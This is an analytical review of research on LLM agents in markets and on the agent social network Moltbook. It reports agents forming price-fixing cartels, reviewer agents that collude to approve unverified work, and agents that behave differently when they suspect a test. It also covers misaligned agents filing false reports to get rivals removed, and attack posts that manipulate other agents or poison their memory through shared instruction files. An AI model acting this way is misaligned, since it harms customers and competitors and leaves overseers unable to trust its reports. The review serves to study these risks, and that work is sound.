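Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, the risk of punishment seemed to matter more than principle. In one passage, it skipped a deal as "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that refuses for this reason may collude once it concludes that nobody is checking.

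### Larger markets

The Arena has had three or four sellers, and its customers follow a formula. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which the three buyers and three sellers are all agents. The prompts explained how to send messages and said that agents could stay silent. Agents running on every model tested formed cartels. Because the number of rounds was fixed, perfectly calculating sellers should undercut each other in the last round and, by the kiosk argument, in every earlier round too. The agents evidently did not reason that way, or did not act on it.

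Messages can show that agents proposed a cartel and that others accepted, but the bids are needed to tell whether it worked. The cleanest check would be to rerun the same auctions without messaging and measure how much prices fall.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market, from search to payment. Agents acting for customers find businesses, question them and may negotiate, while other agents answer for the businesses. The simulation uses invented customers and businesses to measure how much both sides gain from trading and how susceptible the agents are to manipulation and bias. It was not designed to test whether businesses fix prices, but unlike the Arena, it has buyers that can question several businesses.

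Such buyers could weaken a cartel or strengthen it. If a customer's agent compares 20 offers in a second, a seller that undercuts wins far more business, and with 20 equal sellers the required discount factor in the simple market is 0.95. But if sellers can also query one another's prices that quickly, they will notice a cut at once and can respond before the cut earns much. Nobody can tell from experiments with two or three sellers which effect would be larger.

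### Does collusion outlast its reward?

If agents collude only because they are rewarded for it, they should stop when the reward is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this on a different kind of collusion, between two agents that check each other's work. The checking rule was impossible to satisfy and the reward favored acceptance, so pairs began approving work that neither agent had verified. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and continued it under changed conditions, using models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google.

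Many pairs kept approving unverified work after they learned the reward had ended, and a penalty made no significant difference. When a new agent replaced one of the two and there was no reward, the remaining agent still approved some unverified work, but the new agent never did. With the reward, the agents colluded again, even when the new agent ran on a different model.

Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, though keeping part of it was often enough to sustain the behavior. Repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible also ended it, and the same agents then rejected faulty work as reliably as new ones. No repair removes sellers' temptation to charge more. The memory result is more likely to apply to sellers, since those with no record of a price agreement would have to make it again.

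### Does the prompt invite the result?

One objection is that the Arena measures how well models follow an instruction, because telling an agent it will be judged only on its bank balance implies that nothing else counts. The setting also invites collusion, since it allows agents to cooperate and the head office never acts on a complaint. Opus 4.8 reasoned along these lines before it raised its prices, noting that price coordination "isn't flagged as against rules here".

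The usual reply is that real owners give such prompts. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office for about a month, and its instructions included "Your task is to generate profits". Andon Labs was a partner in that project too, and almost the same sentence appears in Vending-Bench 2, so these examples reflect one company's habit more than what owners generally do. Fish and colleagues offer broader evidence that the question is practical, noting that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The instructions given to these tools are not public, and their use is not evidence of collusion.

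A better answer to the objection is that GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same goal as the models that formed cartels, but stayed out. So the prompt gives models a reason to collude, but whether they do depends a good deal on their training. For agents that only see prices, the prompt's wording matters less than the objection implies, since both of Fish and colleagues' prompts led to prices above the competitive level.

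A more serious problem is that some agents recognize they are in a simulation. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run proposed it as "market stabilization". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the single-player benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model also suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake.

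This could bias the results either way. An agent that thinks no real customer will pay the higher price may collude more freely than it would in a real shop, and one that thinks an examiner is reading its emails may behave better than usual. Rerunning the Arena with one added sentence telling agents that the owner forbids price agreements with competitors would at least separate agents that collude because they think it is allowed from those that would collude regardless.

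## Do agents police one another?

Researchers have found many objections among agents on Moltbook but very few penalties. A comment that warns against a post is only an objection. Penalties include downvotes, which reduce score and karma, exclusion, which takes away an agent's audience, and removal, which takes away its account. In the vending-machine games, a seller can penalize a cheating rival by starting a price war, which costs the rival money, or only object by sending an angry email.

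### Warnings under risky posts

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents reply to posts that might lead others to act. Their early data contain 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained a cue from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They also sorted the comments by keyword. Phrases like "unsafe" or "don't do this" marked a comment as enforcing a norm, and "good idea" marked it as an endorsement.

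Most comments were neutral or fit no category, and endorsements outnumbered warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Manik and Wang call this difference significant, though they show it only in a chart and describe no statistical test. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

Even the direction is uncertain, because the word lists can't show whether a reply agrees with the post. Suppose an agent posts "You should never install a skill without reading it", and another replies "Unread skills are risky". The post counts as action-inducing because of "should", and the reply counts as a warning because of "risky", although the two agents agree. The sample also has only about one comment for every seven posts. Zhang and colleagues used a fuller copy of the same archive, with two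 and a half comments per post.

Zhang and colleagues give actual rates for a narrower group of posts. They searched for patterns typical of attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents or extract data from them, and then sorted the replies:

- 7.5% were defensive, meaning that they warned about the post or reported it.
- 4.9% were compliant.
- 17.0% treated the post as a philosophical topic.

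The remaining 71% or so were neutral. Defensive replies outnumbered compliant ones by three to two, but more than nine in ten replies raised no objection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents often mistake a threat for an interesting idea, especially when the post calls on them to "awaken" or break free, which would explain why so few objected.

### Complaints about token minting

The mbc-20 posts, which accounts published in a fixed format to claim free tokens, were much easier for agents to recognize. Feng and colleagues used these minting posts to test whether communities defend their own norms. They started with 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts each and excluded 29 whose descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency or trading. Minting posts appeared in 47 of the remaining 160.

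The researchers then collected posts in these 160 submolts that discussed the minting in ordinary language. After removing duplicates, they had 886 posts, of which 305 (34%) were complaints. They rated 217 complaints as strong, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam", and 88 as mild, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". The other 581 posts mentioned the minting without judging it.

| Submolts | Total | Discussed the minting | Complained |
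|---|---|---|---|
| With minting posts | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| Without minting posts | 113 | 60 | 30 |

Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in the second row as enforcement across community boundaries. A simpler reading is that agents were complaining about the site as a whole. An agent's feed can show posts from many submolts, so the agent may see minting in one submolt and complain in another. The first row is better evidence that communities defend themselves, since complaints appeared in 45% of the submolts with minting posts and 27% of those without.

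The same data contain nearly 600,000 minting posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint about them, although the count excludes complaints made in comments. The complaints also had little chance of persuading anyone, since a script that only mints tokens does not read replies.

### Hardly any downvotes

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted votes over Moltbook's first 40 days. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and 99.1% of posts received none. They also identified the ten authors who had produced the most harmful content, counting toxic, manipulative and malicious texts as harmful.

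| Votes on | Upvotes | Downvotes | Downvotes per 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,156,630 | 19,340 | 6.1 |
| All comments | 851,483 | 1,084 | 1.3 |
| The ten most harmful authors | 80,291 | 218 | 2.7 |

On Reddit, the figure is typically 100 to 200.

The ten authors' 80,291 upvotes come from the volume of their output. Dividing their harmful output by its share of everything they wrote gives about 276,000 posts and comments, so each item earned about 0.3 upvotes on average. The average for all authors in the classified data was about 0.9. The lower rate doesn't prove disapproval, because comments earn far fewer upvotes than posts and these accounts may have written mainly comments.

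One of the ten accounts received 165 of the 218 downvotes. It also had the highest share of harmful output, 99.1%, so a few agents may have been voting selectively. But the account with the next-highest share, 93.9%, received no downvotes.

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts averaged 309 points, six times the average of 51 for other posts, but this gap is poor evidence that agents rewarded attacks. The attack detector flagged 15,915 posts and comments, so at that average attack posts had at most 4.9 million points in total, and just four posts had 2.8 million of them. Three of the four came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, accounts that Li attributes to a single controller, and the voting system had a known flaw at the time. Moltbook probably corrected the inflated scores later, because no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data has more than 7,858 upvotes.

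Downvotes may have been a weak penalty. Agents with negative karma received comments on 49.6% of their posts, compared with 40.4% across the platform, and averaged 63 comments per post. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to provocative accounts that set off waves of automated comments.

### How both findings can be true

The studies of objections and the study of votes measured different actions, and an agent can write "this looks unsafe" under a post without voting on it. Manik and Wang also compared proportions, and warnings can be twice as common under one kind of post as under another but still rare under both. Feng and colleagues looked only at posts that discussed the minting, which leaves out every agent that saw it and didn't discuss it.

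One of Zerhoudi and colleagues' results conflicts with the others. A program trained on human debates compared comments with the texts they answered and found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.5% of replies to attack posts that were defensive, even allowing for how few posts were attacks. Feng and colleagues used a language model to detect open hostility between agents and found it in 3.6% of comments on non-hostile posts. The debate-trained program probably misses politely worded objections, so the vote counts are much better evidence than the 0.01% figure.

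### How much was there to object to?

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs classed 18.28% of Moltbook posts as harmful, while Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of posts and comments were harmful.

| | *When Agents Talk* | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 228,684 posts | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative, such as fear appeals | 12.88% | 17.3% |
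| Malicious, such as scams and privacy leaks | 1.48% | 7.2% |
| All harmful content | 18.28% | 27.6% |

The manipulative category accounts for most of both totals. Its definition also covers love-bombing, anti-human rhetoric, exclusionary language and demands for obedience, so a joke manifesto or a sermon from the lobster church could easily qualify. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, half of all manipulative items were about identity, a topic that includes memory, consciousness and existence. Much of the category may therefore be agents writing dramatically about themselves. When 10a Labs checked about 400 posts by hand, its reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often over this category, and 10a Labs warns that the category may capture too much.

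Without the manipulative category, the totals fall to 5.2% and 10.3%. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from malicious content. Differing definitions cannot explain the gap, because both studies define the three harmful categories in nearly the same words. Zerhoudi and colleagues took their wording from *Humans welcome to observe* by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

The labeling methods differ more. 10a Labs had a language model judge each post, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled most texts by their resemblance to 44,376 example posts. Every label had 20 groups of examples, even rare ones like "malicious", which makes rare labels easy to overcount. All the example posts date from January, so the method labeled six weeks of content using examples from the first five days.

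It is also unclear who labeled those examples. Zerhoudi and colleagues say two human experts did, but the page for the data from Jiang and colleagues' study, *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations*, lists GPT-5.2 as the labeler of a set of exactly the same size. If these are the same labels, both estimates depend largely on language models' judgment.

Differences in sampling also affect the results. Comments make up 84% of the texts that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified, while 10a Labs looked only at posts. In the larger dataset, the malicious share falls to 3.4% without the economic texts, which are repetitive and so easy to mislabel in bulk. In *When Agents Talk*, 7,179 of the harmful posts came from the two spam floods of 31 January. Without them, its harmful share would be about 15.6%.

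Zhang and colleagues' attack detector provides a third estimate. Its 15,915 matches equal 3.3% of the posts and comments in their archive, though they round this to about 4%. Their more widely quoted figure, 28.7%, is the share of posts that touch on any safety-related theme, including ethics and defense, so it is not an estimate of harm.

The narrow estimates run from about 1.5% to 7% of content, and the lower end is better checked. In *When Agents Talk*, 1.48% of posts is 3,378 posts in 17 days, so agents had plenty to act on. The ten most harmful accounts produced 20.5% of everything Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as harmful, so excluding them would have made a visible difference.

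### What happens when agents can remove one another?

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows that agents will impose a serious penalty on one another if they have the means. The researchers simulated three settings: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Every agent's prompt listed the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and offered a way to report violations. In the simplest version, one report permanently removed the accused agent.

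Half of the agents were well behaved. The other half ran on a model that the researchers had either prompted to win at all costs or trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Well-behaved agents mostly reported real violations. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

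In the lake setting, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. A company that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. In the other two settings, an agent gains from the removal of any competitor, even one that has broken no rule. Self-interest can therefore make agents enforce a norm, but only when they benefit specifically from removing offenders.

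Ye and Steinhardt then looked for rules that are harder to abuse. One gives each agent a reliability score based on *v*, the number of its reports that a small language model has confirmed, and *f*, the number it has rejected:

reliability = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at two thirds. The platform investigates an accused agent only when the scores of those reporting it add up to at least that much. Because an agent can hide false reports among true ones, another version makes each false report cost more than the last:

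reliability = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

With *k* = 3, the two versions compare as follows:

| Confirmed reports | Rejected reports | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Under the simple score, two agents that each lie half the time can still trigger an investigation together. Under the escalating score, it takes four such agents once each has lied three times, and ten once each has lied ten times. The escalating score was the best or second-best of five methods in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing any agent that files a rejected report sometimes worked better, but it also punished agents for honest mistakes, and in one combination it did worse than chance.

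Agents on Moltbook seldom used their power to downvote, which may have been lucky for the platform. A single owner can run many accounts and could have used them to bury honest agents' posts as easily as spam.

### Why do agents object but seldom sanction?

Lack of memory is a weak explanation for the missing downvotes, because an agent can downvote the post it is reading without remembering anything about its author. Memory matters more for lasting exclusion, since an agent that starts each visit with a blank history cannot recognize a repeat offender. Memory also affects whether penalties deter the offender. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that agents edit together, argues that deterrence alone won't work on agents that retain nothing and lose little socially, so it adds limits that work whether or not the offender learns from them, such as slowing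 down its edits.

A second possible explanation is that agents gain nothing by policing one another. This is an obstacle in human groups, since everyone benefits from better behavior but only the punisher gives something up to get it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recreates the problem with language models in a game where players must give up one token to take three from someone else. A downvote on Moltbook takes only a single request to the site, so the effort can't be what stops agents. But downvoting also earns them nothing, whereas a public warning can earn karma. In *When Agents Talk*, 113 much-discussed posts on malicious skills and trust in code averaged 51 upvotes. However, Li and colleagues found no sign that agents adapt what they write to the votes they receive, so a wish for karma probably doesn't explain the warnings.

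The missing checklist step is the better-supported explanation. Commenting was part of the routine that agents ran at every visit, but voting was not added until March. This also explains why 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. An agent that disliked a post could say so in the comment it was going to write anyway, while voting required an extra action that was not on its checklist.

The checklist doesn't explain why the votes agents did cast were almost all positive, but their training might, because developers train language models to be pleasant to users. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents' flattering tone persisted through six changes to the platform's instructions. Feng and colleagues likewise found much less hostility in agents' comments than in Reddit users' comments, and most of the hostile comments got no reply. Most comments on Moltbook get no reply whatever they contain,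 so agents weren't necessarily shunning the hostile ones.

Moltbook's instructions may also have skewed votes toward approval. Its files generally advised agents to upvote helpful posts and reply to wrong ones with corrections, and the voting step added in March asked them to upvote what they enjoyed. Ye and Steinhardt's well-behaved agents were designed to be just as polite, yet they reported offenders when their prompt gave them rules and a way to report violations. Training agents to be agreeable therefore doesn't prevent them from punishing others, though it may make them less likely to do so unasked.

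Moltbook could test the two explanations by adding a step to the checklists of a random half of its agents that tells them to downvote any post asking for another agent's password. If those agents began to downvote such posts, the missing step would have been the main obstacle. If they still ignored or upvoted them, training would be the more likely cause.

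## What happens when the platform changes its rules?

Agents on Moltbook seldom penalize one another, so the site itself does most of the moderation. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points out that, unlike other social networks, Moltbook tries to keep out humans rather than bots.

The site can regulate agents in two ways. Its server can refuse a request or hide a post, which works on any account. Its operators can also write a rule into the instruction files, but this works only if an agent reads the file and its language model follows the rule.

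| Tool | What it does | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Allow 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart, and 48 posts a day | Server, but with gaps |
| Limits on new agents | Allow 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new submolt in the first 24 hours | Stated in rules.md; server enforcement uncertain |
| Topic rule | Bans cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Text in skill.md |
| Verification puzzle | Keeps a post hidden until the agent solves a sum | Server |
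| Spam flag | Marks posts and comments as spam | Server, on an unknown basis |
| Submolt moderators | Curate posts in one community | The agents that hold the role |

At first, some accounts far exceeded the rate limits. Moltbook announced a limit of 100 comments a day per account on 31 January, yet four accounts wrote more than 131,000 comments between them, nearly all on 5 February. The limit would have allowed them 400 that day. The busiest account in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues performed 58,995 actions within 40 days, about ten times what the post and comment limits combined would allow. The server must have enforced the limits late, or not on every account.

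The spam flag also missed at least three quarters of the roughly 533,000 token-minting posts in m/general. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the flag on only 131,657 posts in their whole dataset, a tenth of the total.

Each submolt has an owner, who manages it, and may have moderators, who curate posts and enforce local norms, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Mukherjee and colleagues list the agents with the most such roles. An agent called HughMann came first, with roles in 7 of the 870 submolts in their data, including m/philosophy and m/technology. The list does not show how often these agents removed posts.

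Moltbook also has an AI administrator, Clawd Clawderberg, which began as Matt Schlicht's OpenClaw agent. The Week's *Moltbook* quotes NBC News as reporting that Schlicht had "largely handed the reins" to it. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, it wrote five posts that drew 1,192 comments. The totals for m/announcements are the same, so its posts are almost certainly the five published there. Public data do not show whether it also decides which posts count as spam.

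### A sum in scrambled words

Wilson and colleagues, who ran 13 agents on Moltbook in the spring, describe its verification puzzle. When an agent submits a post, Moltbook sends back a simple sum in garbled spelling. The post stays invisible until the agent answers, and the agent has five minutes to do so. Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures.

*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish AI agents from humans and scripts. The puzzle must be easy for a capable language model, unsolvable by a script that doesn't understand language, and impossible for a human to finish in time. The test uses dense technical passages several hundred tokens long, with questions that require combining information from different parts of the passage.

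Moltbook's sum meets only the first requirement well. Five minutes is plenty of time for a person to solve it, and *When Agents Talk* notes that people can do so by hand or with a language model and then post through the API. A script may not need a model, because it can delete the symbols from "tH/iRrTy", ignore capitals and doubled letters, and look for the nearest number word.

Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a language model was available when the post went out, because an owner can dictate every word of a post and have the agent solve the puzzle.

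### Six edits and what followed

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure how rule changes affect activity on Moltbook. They collected 41 copies of the platform's instruction files (27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md) that the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved between 30 January and 5 March. They compared successive copies and found six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

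| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Comment limit | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | 90.1% of posts got a comment | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents | 32.9 actions on an agent's first day | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts a day there | 4,167 |
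| 25 February | Verification puzzle and looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day, 8.3% flagged as spam | 31,629 posts a day, 15.6% flagged |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

Moltbook published each edit to all its agents at once, so these changes, which the researchers call natural experiments, had no comparison group. The effects of an edit therefore can't be separated from the effects of other events in the same fortnight, and there were many in February.

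### More visits, fewer comments

The 5 February change gave agents eight times as many chances to comment, yet the share of posts with any comment fell by almost two thirds. The typical wait for a first comment also grew, from 36 to 51 seconds. If the timer had determined that wait, visiting eight times as often should have cut it to about 4.5 seconds, other things being equal.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall in the share of posts that got a comment to the number of posts growing faster than the agents' capacity to comment. The minting rush, which peaked four days after the edit, is a more specific explanation. By Ayan's count, only 8.2% of token posts got a comment. Even if ordinary posts kept their 90.1% chance of getting one, the overall share would fall to 32% if token posts made up 71% of the total (0.71 × 8.2 + 0.29 × 90.1 ≈ 32), and on 9 February they made up 96%.

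Some agents may never have switched to the shorter interval. Agents copied the interval into a checklist on their owner's machine when they joined, so one that joined in January would have kept the four-hour interval until something prompted it to update its copy.

### New agents fall silent

The limits of 8 February seem to have sharply reduced new agents' activity, as their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. Nearly all of the decline was in comments. Posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, while comments and other actions, calculated by subtracting posts from the total, fell from about 29 to 0.4.

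The average of 3.57 posts casts doubt on whether the server enforced these limits, because the average could not exceed three if every new agent were held to three posts. The 68,629 new agents after the change wrote at least 39,000 more posts than a limit of three each would allow. The researchers may have counted the first day from an agent's first activity, while Moltbook counted from registration, so some of those agents were no longer new under the rule. If not, the server let the extra posts through.

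The comment figure is far below the cap of 20. A cap can lower an average that far if a few accounts had written nearly all the comments. For example, if one new agent in 100 wrote 2,900 comments and the rest wrote none, the average would be 29, and a cap of 20 would lower it to 0.2. So the limit may well have stopped some heavy commenters.

But the new agents had also changed. Ayan found that 73,750 accounts published their first post on 9 February, the day after the edit, when almost every post was a token operation. Accounts that exist to mint tokens have little reason to comment, whatever the limit. They also tend to post in only one submolt, which fits another finding by Zerhoudi and colleagues, that the number of submolts a new agent used on its first day fell from 1.42 to 1.04.

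Commenting also collapsed among established agents, who were exempt from the new limits, so the limit on newcomers cannot explain the sitewide drop. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, comments across the site fell from as many as 2.2 million a day in early February to under 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

The data could separate these causes. If the server enforced the limits, many new agents should have stopped at exactly 3 posts or 20 comments and resumed a day later. Repeating the comparison without accounts that minted tokens would show how much of the 88% remains.

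### Where the cryptocurrency posts went

On 14 February, a new sentence appeared in skill.md: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but their share of m/general's posts slipped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Dividing the number of cryptocurrency posts by their share gives the total:

- Before: 24,055 ÷ 0.405 = 59,395 posts a day
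- After: 4,167 ÷ 0.357 = 11,672 posts a day

| Posts a day in m/general | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Everything else | 35,340 | 7,505 | −79% |
| Total | 59,395 | 11,672 | −80% |

Posts that the rule allowed fell almost as much as posts that it banned. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate as the others, about 5,100 a day would have remained. That leaves roughly 940 posts a day, or 5% of the decline, to attribute to the rule.

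Zerhoudi and colleagues call this change a content filter, but the only evidence of a filter is the sentence in skill.md. A filter on the server would have blocked the 4,167 posts a day that still appeared. Scripts that mint tokens do not read skill.md, so the sentence could have affected them only if an owner noticed it.

Minters had other reasons to stop. A token like CLAW runs out after about 210,000 minting posts, and accounts published more token posts than that on 9 February alone, though for several tokens. Minters who wanted to obey the rule could also move elsewhere, since it covered only m/general. By late March, two submolts devoted to minting, m/mbc20 and m/mbc-20, together held 412,215 posts.

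### What the puzzle kept out

The 25 February edit to skill.md added the verification puzzle and relaxed the instruction to be very selective about following other agents. Over the next week, posts rose by 160%, the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, and cryptocurrency's share of m/general grew from 15.1% to 53.1%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from the increase in spam that the puzzle failed. They suggest that wider following spread marginal content, and that cryptocurrency promoters got around the puzzle or took advantage of the looser rules. But following changes what an agent sees, and it is not obvious why that would make the agent post more than twice as much.

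Their own figures permit a kinder reading. Moltbook labels each post by whether its author solved the puzzle, and multiplying the daily posts by the share with each label gives these numbers:

| Label | Posts a day before | Posts a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7,342 | 8,730 |
| Pending | 3,495 | 21,128 |
| Failed | 1,327 | 1,771 |

About 91% of the additional posts were pending. If Moltbook hid pending posts, as Wilson and colleagues describe, agents browsing the site saw about 8,700 posts a day, only a fifth more than before. Minting scripts that submitted posts without ever answering the puzzle would produce this pattern. The scripts might still have earned their tokens, because Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler could still collect pending posts, and perhaps the program that credited tokens could too.

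Whether the puzzle kept spam out of sight depends on how many of the flagged posts were pending. Anyone can check this in the published dataset, which includes both labels for each post.

The date is also doubtful, because posts carried these labels before 25 February and *When Agents Talk* places the puzzle's introduction in early February. The edit may have documented or extended a system that was already running. If so, the site already had a puzzle during at least part of the "before" period in the comparison.

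### "Do NOT post just because it's been a while"

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced the heartbeat checklist. The new version put replies to activity on the agent's own posts first, asked agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and included the advice "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts then fell by 48%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop directly to that sentence.

The fall looks larger than it would otherwise because it is measured from the week of the surge that followed 25 February. Some of the decline may be the end of that surge, and 17,616 posts a day is still 45% more than the site had before it.

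The mix of posts is also evidence that the sentence was not the main cause. Cryptocurrency's share of m/general fell from 55.2% to 48.4%. If m/general shrank in step with the whole site, its cryptocurrency posts fell by about 54% and its other posts by about 40%. The steeper decline was therefore in cryptocurrency posts, which come mostly from scripts that do not read the checklist. The sentence's advice could still account for part of the 40% decline in other posts.

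The other new instructions had little visible effect:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threads in which the author commented | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Posts with an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues may have underestimated the response. They date the change to about 1 March but split the data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first saved the new checklist, so up to four days of data under the new instructions may count as "before".

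### Do hard limits work better than advice?

The evidence from the six changes does not clearly support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. They count the cryptocurrency ban and the advice against habitual posting among the constraints that worked, but both are written instructions that an agent can ignore. The comment limit, which is clearly a hard constraint, had no visible effect.

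They also claim, more narrowly, that agents ignore advice in a reference file until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. This is more plausible, since a model that works through a list is likely to do what is on it. It also fits the near-absence of votes on comments before March. But when Moltbook added steps for voting and replying, the numbers of votes and replies hardly changed in the days the study covers.

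A limit that the server enforces on every request should work whatever the agent's model does, and nothing in these data contradicts that. But the study infers enforcement from the wording of the files. A more direct test would be to send a few requests over the limit and record whether the server refuses them.

### One file, many thousands of agents

Because agents download heartbeat.md at every visit, an edit to it spreads quickly. If visits are spread evenly over a 30-minute interval, half of the agents receive an edit within 15 minutes and all of them within 30. Under the old four-hour interval, an edit took two hours to reach half of them and four to reach all.

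Edits to skill.md spread more slowly. Agents copy the file to their owner's machine when they join, so new agents get a new rule immediately, but older agents get it only when they download the file again. This is another reason to expect the cryptocurrency ban to have little effect in its first week.

A shared file is attractive as a moderation tool because Moltbook can edit it to change the default behavior of thousands of agents before they act, without identifying or banning anyone. Moderators on a human platform deal with offenders one by one, after the offense. The files can have a large effect even when nobody intends it. Their posting examples, for instance, helped send most posts to m/general.

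The method reaches only accounts that read the file, so it doesn't affect scripts or people posing as agents. It also seems to have little effect on habits that come from a model's training, such as the agents' flattering tone and similar self-descriptions, which persisted through all six edits.

The same channel is a single point of failure, as Willison warned in the site's first days. Removing a malicious text afterward might not be enough. Platformer reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that an agent can store harmless-looking fragments in its memory and later assemble them into a working attack.

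None of the six edits was an attack, but this is weak evidence that no attack happened. The archive saved heartbeat.md only 12 times in about five weeks, so it would probably not include a malicious version that stayed up for an hour.

Agents discussed a closely related danger in the post with the most comments in Mukherjee and colleagues' data. The post, by Eudaemon_0, has a title ending "skill.md is an unsigned binary", and 895 different agents commented on it. A digital signature lets a program check who published a file. Signing heartbeat.md would protect agents from an intruder who broke into the server without obtaining the signing key, but not from the site's owner, who holds the key.

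Owners could protect against both by keeping a fixed copy of the file and approving each new version themselves. Moltbook could then no longer change its agents' behavior within half an hour, for good purposes or bad.

### Searching for coordinated accounts

A platform can look for groups of accounts that act together instead of instructing agents. Mukherjee and colleagues built the *MoltGraph* dataset to help find such groups. It covers 28 January to 26 February and records 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, with the time of each action. It has only about one-eighteenth as many posts as Feng and colleagues merged for almost the same period.

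The dataset also includes 31 snapshots of the posts agents could see in Moltbook's feeds, which a crawler saved about twice a day. Researchers can use these to study whether a burst of comments or votes on a post led to more exposure later.

A coordination episode is, by default, at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same post or comment within ten minutes. The researchers found 5,479 episodes on posts, which on average involved 8.78 agents and lasted four minutes. They also report 13 episodes on comments, with an average of 4.15 agents. The average can't be below the five-agent minimum, so there is an error in either the calculation or the reporting.

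Posts with an episode received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days than similar posts from the same submolt and time, and appeared 243% more often in the saved feeds. Much of the first figure follows from the definition of an episode, because the total includes the episode's own comments and votes. If comparison posts drew two comments or votes each, the 8.78 agents in an average episode would put a post 339% ahead even if nobody else responded to it. A post that is popular for ordinary reasons will also attract five agents in ten minutes and continue to draw responses afterward.

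*MoltGraph* links the founder's X account to 2,328 agents, a fifth of the total, and Mukherjee and colleagues explain that Schlicht created many agents for maintenance and testing. Excluding activity linked to that account reduces the two increases to 365% and 105%. But the linked agents include Eudaemon_0, which promoted a messaging app that its own owner had made, and others that look like ordinary users' agents. Some of the links may be errors, in which case excluding those agents would remove real participants.

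### How accurate is the detection?

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a dataset but did not train or test a detector, so there is no accuracy figure. They label a post as a suspected target if Moltbook flagged it as spam and several agents engaged with it in a short burst, and they label an agent as suspect if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. They warn that these provisional, unchecked labels may wrongly flag some posts and agents and miss others.

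A detector trained on such labels would learn to reproduce Moltbook's spam flag, including what it misses. To measure the detector's accuracy, researchers would need accounts they know to be coordinated or independent, such as a fleet they run themselves and agents whose owners can confirm that the agents act separately.

Agents that share a model, a timer and a feed could easily trigger the five-agent rule. Suppose 1,000 unconnected agents each visit every 30 minutes at random times, so that about 333 load the feed in any ten minutes. If each has a 3% chance of commenting on the top post, the post will draw ten comments on average in that time, and the chance of at least five is about 97%. Nearly every top post would then count as an episode, even though no agent had responded to another.

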